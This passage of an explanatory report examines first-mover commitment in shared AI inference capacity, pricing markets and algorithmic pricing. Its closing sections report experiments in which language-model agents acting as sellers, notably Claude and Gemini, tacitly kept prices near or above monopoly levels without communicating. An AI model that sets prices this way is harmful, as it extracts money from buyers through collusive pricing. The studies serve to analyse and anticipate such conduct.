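In the last row of the table, the server pauses the follower's jobs whenever any of the leader's are waiting. The follower's jobs then never slow the leader's, so the follower bears all the congestion it adds. It therefore adds as much work as a planner would choose, and the social cost falls to its minimum. The leader gains nothing by going first, because its delay no longer depends on what the follower does. But the follower's cost is 84% higher than when both choose at once without priorities.

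This result depends on both companies having the same alternative. If the company with priority had a much better alternative than the other company, it would fill the server with jobs that could easily have gone elsewhere.

Providers already sell different degrees of priority. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) reports that, on a large platform offering many models, the median listed price for priority service was twice the standard price. For "flex" service, which may be slower or unavailable at busy times, it was half the standard price. An early claim on fast service can also use up more capacity than its token count suggests. Fast responses require smaller batches, so each token of interactive work displaces more than one token of work that can wait.

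A provider could instead charge companies for the congestion they cause. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) assigns each model a price that reflects the full cost of sending it more traffic, including the delay to other jobs. If each company in the example had to pay for the delay its jobs add to the other's, the follower would bring the load to exactly 0.553, unless the leader had already claimed more. Going first could still determine who uses the server, but it would not change the total delay.

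The tier prices that Zhu describes stay the same whether the servers are busy or idle, so they don't work this way. Zhu proposes a price for deferrable work that changes with demand. In a simulated week with 512 processors, this price raised the provider's profit by 7.4% compared with a fixed half-price tier and left the buyers of deferrable work better off. However, it is designed to maximise profit, so it generally exceeds the cost of the congestion a job causes.

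### Rate limits can make an early claim permanent

Many services refuse requests when they are full rather than let long delays build up. The sender's rule for how quickly to try again then affects whether an early claim lasts.

Novotny and colleagues describe a system at Meta that sends more than 300 million requests a day to language models. Every 15 seconds, it checks what share of its requests the servers refused. If the share is 2% or less, it raises its sending rate by 3%. Otherwise it cuts the rate by 1%, 15% or 50%, depending on the share refused. The rule is designed for a single controller that manages all of Meta's requests to a given pool of capacity, so it does not need to divide the pool fairly between senders.

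If two rival companies used this rule on the same pool, both would have roughly the same share of their requests refused and would change their rates by the same percentage. A company that started with 600 requests a second against its rival's 100 would therefore keep its six-to-one advantage. Being early would be as good as a commitment, even though neither company had promised anything. If both instead added a fixed amount to their rates when the pool had room and halved them when it was full, the gap between them would halve with every cut.

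An agent that ignored refusals while others backed off could take most of the pool under either rule. A quota for each caller prevents this but may act late. One quota at Meta counts tokens only when a response is complete, so it lets through more work than the caller's budget allows before it starts refusing requests.

The provider can also respond to an early claim by adding servers, but Novotny and colleagues report that a new copy of a model typically takes more than two minutes to load and that two fleet expansions took 13 and 27 minutes. Keeping delays low also requires spare machines. In a test in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026), a controller that accounted for queueing missed its delay target in 7 of 127 checks. A controller based only on throughput missed it in 27 of 128, but used fewer servers on average.

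### Reserved capacity

A company can also buy computing capacity in advance. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* sells capacity that exceeds a customer's ordinary rate limits and remains available at peak times. Chowdhry's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also offers commitments of one, two or three years, with larger discounts for longer terms.

A reservation is easier to believe than an announcement because the buyer has already paid and has little reason to leave the capacity unused. But rivals may never see the contract, in which case they can respond only to the delays and refusals they experience. They may experience none if the provider uses the money to add capacity, because the buyer's first move then displaces no one.

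Reservations can also waste capacity. Suppose the provider splits the server in the example into two half-speed servers, one for each company. At the same loads, the delay doubles from 2.70 to 5.40, partly because one server can sit idle while jobs wait for the other. Lending out unused capacity would avoid some of this waste, as would better scheduling by the buyer. Meta's system, for example, has used an average of 95.8% of one reservation since the provider changed its admission rules.

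### Choosing between providers

Large customers can divide their work among several AI providers, as the companies in the earlier examples divide traffic among links. Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, use the large-player model to describe this choice. Each customer minimises a combination of price, delay and congestion, minus the value it places on each provider's model. Congestion is the provider's load divided by its capacity, so it rises in proportion to load.

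The model accounts for about 90% of the variation in traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many providers. This is some evidence that the theory suits AI services, but not that any customer commits first, because Guo and colleagues treat the observed traffic as an equilibrium in which customers choose simultaneously. They also assume that congestion grows linearly with traffic, which leaves out the steep rise near capacity.

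The leader in their game is a provider that sets its price before customers choose. For a customer, a price works like a fixed delay. The earlier formula for two shared links therefore implies that a customer that commits first does less harm when the two providers' prices offset differences in speed and quality. A provider can also lead by deciding which of its models handles each request. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) notes that these routing rules are hidden in practice, so users may have to adapt without seeing them.

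### The same sums in a market

In a network with a fixed-delay alternative, each player maximises the time it saves, x(c − X). Companies that sell goods can face the same problem. Suppose two sellers have no costs and the market price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. A seller with output q earns q(12 − Q), which has the same form. Economists call this Cournot competition, and Polpinit uses it to introduce selfish leadership in routing.

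Buyers' gain in the table is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay.

| | Total output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 8 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Leader fixes its output | 9 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Leader matches the follower's output | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

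When the leader fixes its output, joint profit falls from 32 to 27, or by 5/32, the same proportion as the fall in the combined time saving on a shared link. But the total gain to buyers and sellers rises, because buyers gain 8.5 from the lower price. Extra load on the network's fast link just slows everyone on it, whereas in the market the money that sellers lose on each unit goes to buyers, who also get an extra unit of the good.

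Whether a commitment is harmful therefore depends on whose costs and benefits are counted, and the answer can also reverse when the leader commits to a rule. In the two-link example, a leader that promised to match the follower's flow reduced the social cost to the planner's minimum. In the market, the same promise leads the sellers to produce as little as a monopoly would, and the total falls to 54.

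Even a fixed output can lower the combined gains of buyers and sellers if a high-cost seller leads. The earlier shared-cable example corresponds to a market with a price of 10 − Q, where seller A has no costs and seller B pays 3 per unit. If B leads, buyers gain 1.9, but the sellers together lose 2.6 because B's output replaces some of A's cheaper output. If A leads, buyers gain and the sellers' joint profit rises.

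### Leading on price

Many sellers set prices and let buyers decide how much to buy. If one of them commits to a higher price, its rival has a reason to charge more too. This differs from competition on output, where committing to produce more gives the rival a reason to produce less.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) gives an example with two sellers, A and B, that offer similar products and have no costs. The quantity each sells equals 1 minus 0.75 times its own price, plus 0.5 times its rival's price. The buyers' gains in the table follow from the same demand formula.

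| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| A commits to a price | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 2.11 | 3.70 |
| A commits to a fast pricing rule | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 2.94 |
| Cartel | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

When A commits to a price, both sellers gain and buyers lose more than the sellers gain. The follower gains about six times as much as the leader, because it can charge slightly less and win some of the leader's customers. Each seller would therefore rather have the other go first.

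A pricing algorithm can remove this disadvantage by reacting quickly to the rival's price. In the third row, A's algorithm charges 1.93 as long as B charges 2.15. If B charges anything else, the algorithm immediately switches to whatever price is then best for A. B could earn at most 0.76 by deviating, which it already earns by complying. A's rule works like the leader's threat to flood link 1 in the earlier threshold-rule example, but this threat pushes prices above the cartel's average.

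These figures are for an extreme case, in which A reacts instantly, values future profits as much as present ones and never changes its algorithm. B knows the rule and maximises only its current profit, so the two are not colluding in the usual sense. If A's speed advantage is smaller, prices rise less, but A still earns more than its share of a cartel's profit if its reaction applies for more than about half the time between B's price changes. Brown and MacKay also show that prices can rise when B doesn't know about the algorithm and adjusts its price in response to its own profits.

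The commitment needs no smart contract. A company that reprograms its software only occasionally is committed in the meantime.

Even a rule that sounds competitive can raise prices. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by $3. In Brown and MacKay's market, suppose A always charges 0.1 less than B. B can no longer win customers from A by cutting its price, because A's price falls too. B therefore does best to charge 1.90, and A charges 1.80. Without the rule, both would charge 1.00.

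Some retailers have the speed advantage that the model requires. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) tracked the prices of allergy drugs at five large online retailers. Two changed prices within the hour, one daily and two weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. Using a model fitted to the market's average prices and market shares, Brown and MacKay estimate that prices were 5% higher than if all five retailers had set them simultaneously. That estimate depends on the model, and retailers may charge different prices for reasons unrelated to speed.

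Evidence from petrol stations is mixed on whether one company can raise prices alone. In a German study, Assad and colleagues found that margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Byrne and colleagues studied a market in which a legal settlement stopped one retailer from quickly seeing and reacting to its rivals' prices, and found that differences in pricing speed raise prices.

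### High prices without threats

A first mover can also cause high prices with an algorithm that makes no threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers in a market where the cheaper one gets all the customers. Buyers will pay up to 1, and the sellers have no costs. If both sellers choose their prices at the same time, competition drives prices almost to zero.

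The first seller commits to a no-regret learning algorithm, the kind discussed earlier for followers. The second seller knows this when it chooses its own pricing method. Suppose the second seller picks a random price between 0 and 1 each round. If the first seller charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p, so its algorithm learns to charge 1/2 and earns 0.25 per round on average. The second seller earns 0.125, so buyers pay 0.375 on average, even though the second seller never reacts to the first.

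The second seller can do better with a lottery that gives the first seller's algorithm almost the same average profit at every price from 0.37 to 1, and slightly more at prices close to 1. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average. This matches the level that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically. Their theorem guarantees both sellers a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit whenever the second seller's method earns at least as much as random pricing, but the fractions they prove are small, about 1% for random pricing.

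The seller that commits first adapts its prices, so the second seller acts like the patient leader in the earlier section on learning followers. If both sellers use common no-regret methods, prices fall to the competitive level. The model has only two sellers. Its buyers purchase the same amount at any price up to 1, so high prices move money from buyers to sellers without reducing their combined gain.

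### AI agents as sellers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested how language models set prices in a simulated market with four sellers. The equilibrium price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, but could not communicate with the others. The instructions mentioned neither coordination nor undercutting.

When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini agents 72%, DeepSeek agents 24% and GPT agents none. Buyers did not benefit in the GPT case, because average prices drifted up to 2.62, well above the monopoly level. With one seller from each provider, the group captured only 2% of the extra profit on average.

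In mixed markets, Gemini acted much like a price leader. It always opened at 3.00, higher than the other models' average opening prices, and tended to settle highest. After the first 30 rounds, it changed its price in only 8% of rounds and responded to only 22% of new undercuts by cutting its price. DeepSeek and Claude agents charged slightly less and earned more, as followers do in the theory. But nothing bound Gemini to its price, and all the agents set prices at the same time, so the experiment tested a habit of charging high prices rather than a commitment. Lee used each provider's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, and stronger models may behave differently.

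Prices also depend on how a company connects a model to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two set-ups in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a single price every round kept prices high when they faced each other. Agents that saw a summary of their own results and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices.

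When Bichler and colleagues mixed agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes led by holding a high price while the other learned to charge just below it. The leader occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. A lasting commitment to the high price would have prevented those cuts, so part of the leader's profit came from its freedom to change its price.

It is unclear how often real sellers will behave like this. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents care less about future profits than others, since those agents have more to gain from undercutting. It also notes that companies have only recently begun using language models for pricing, so there is not yet enough public data to test these results in real markets.
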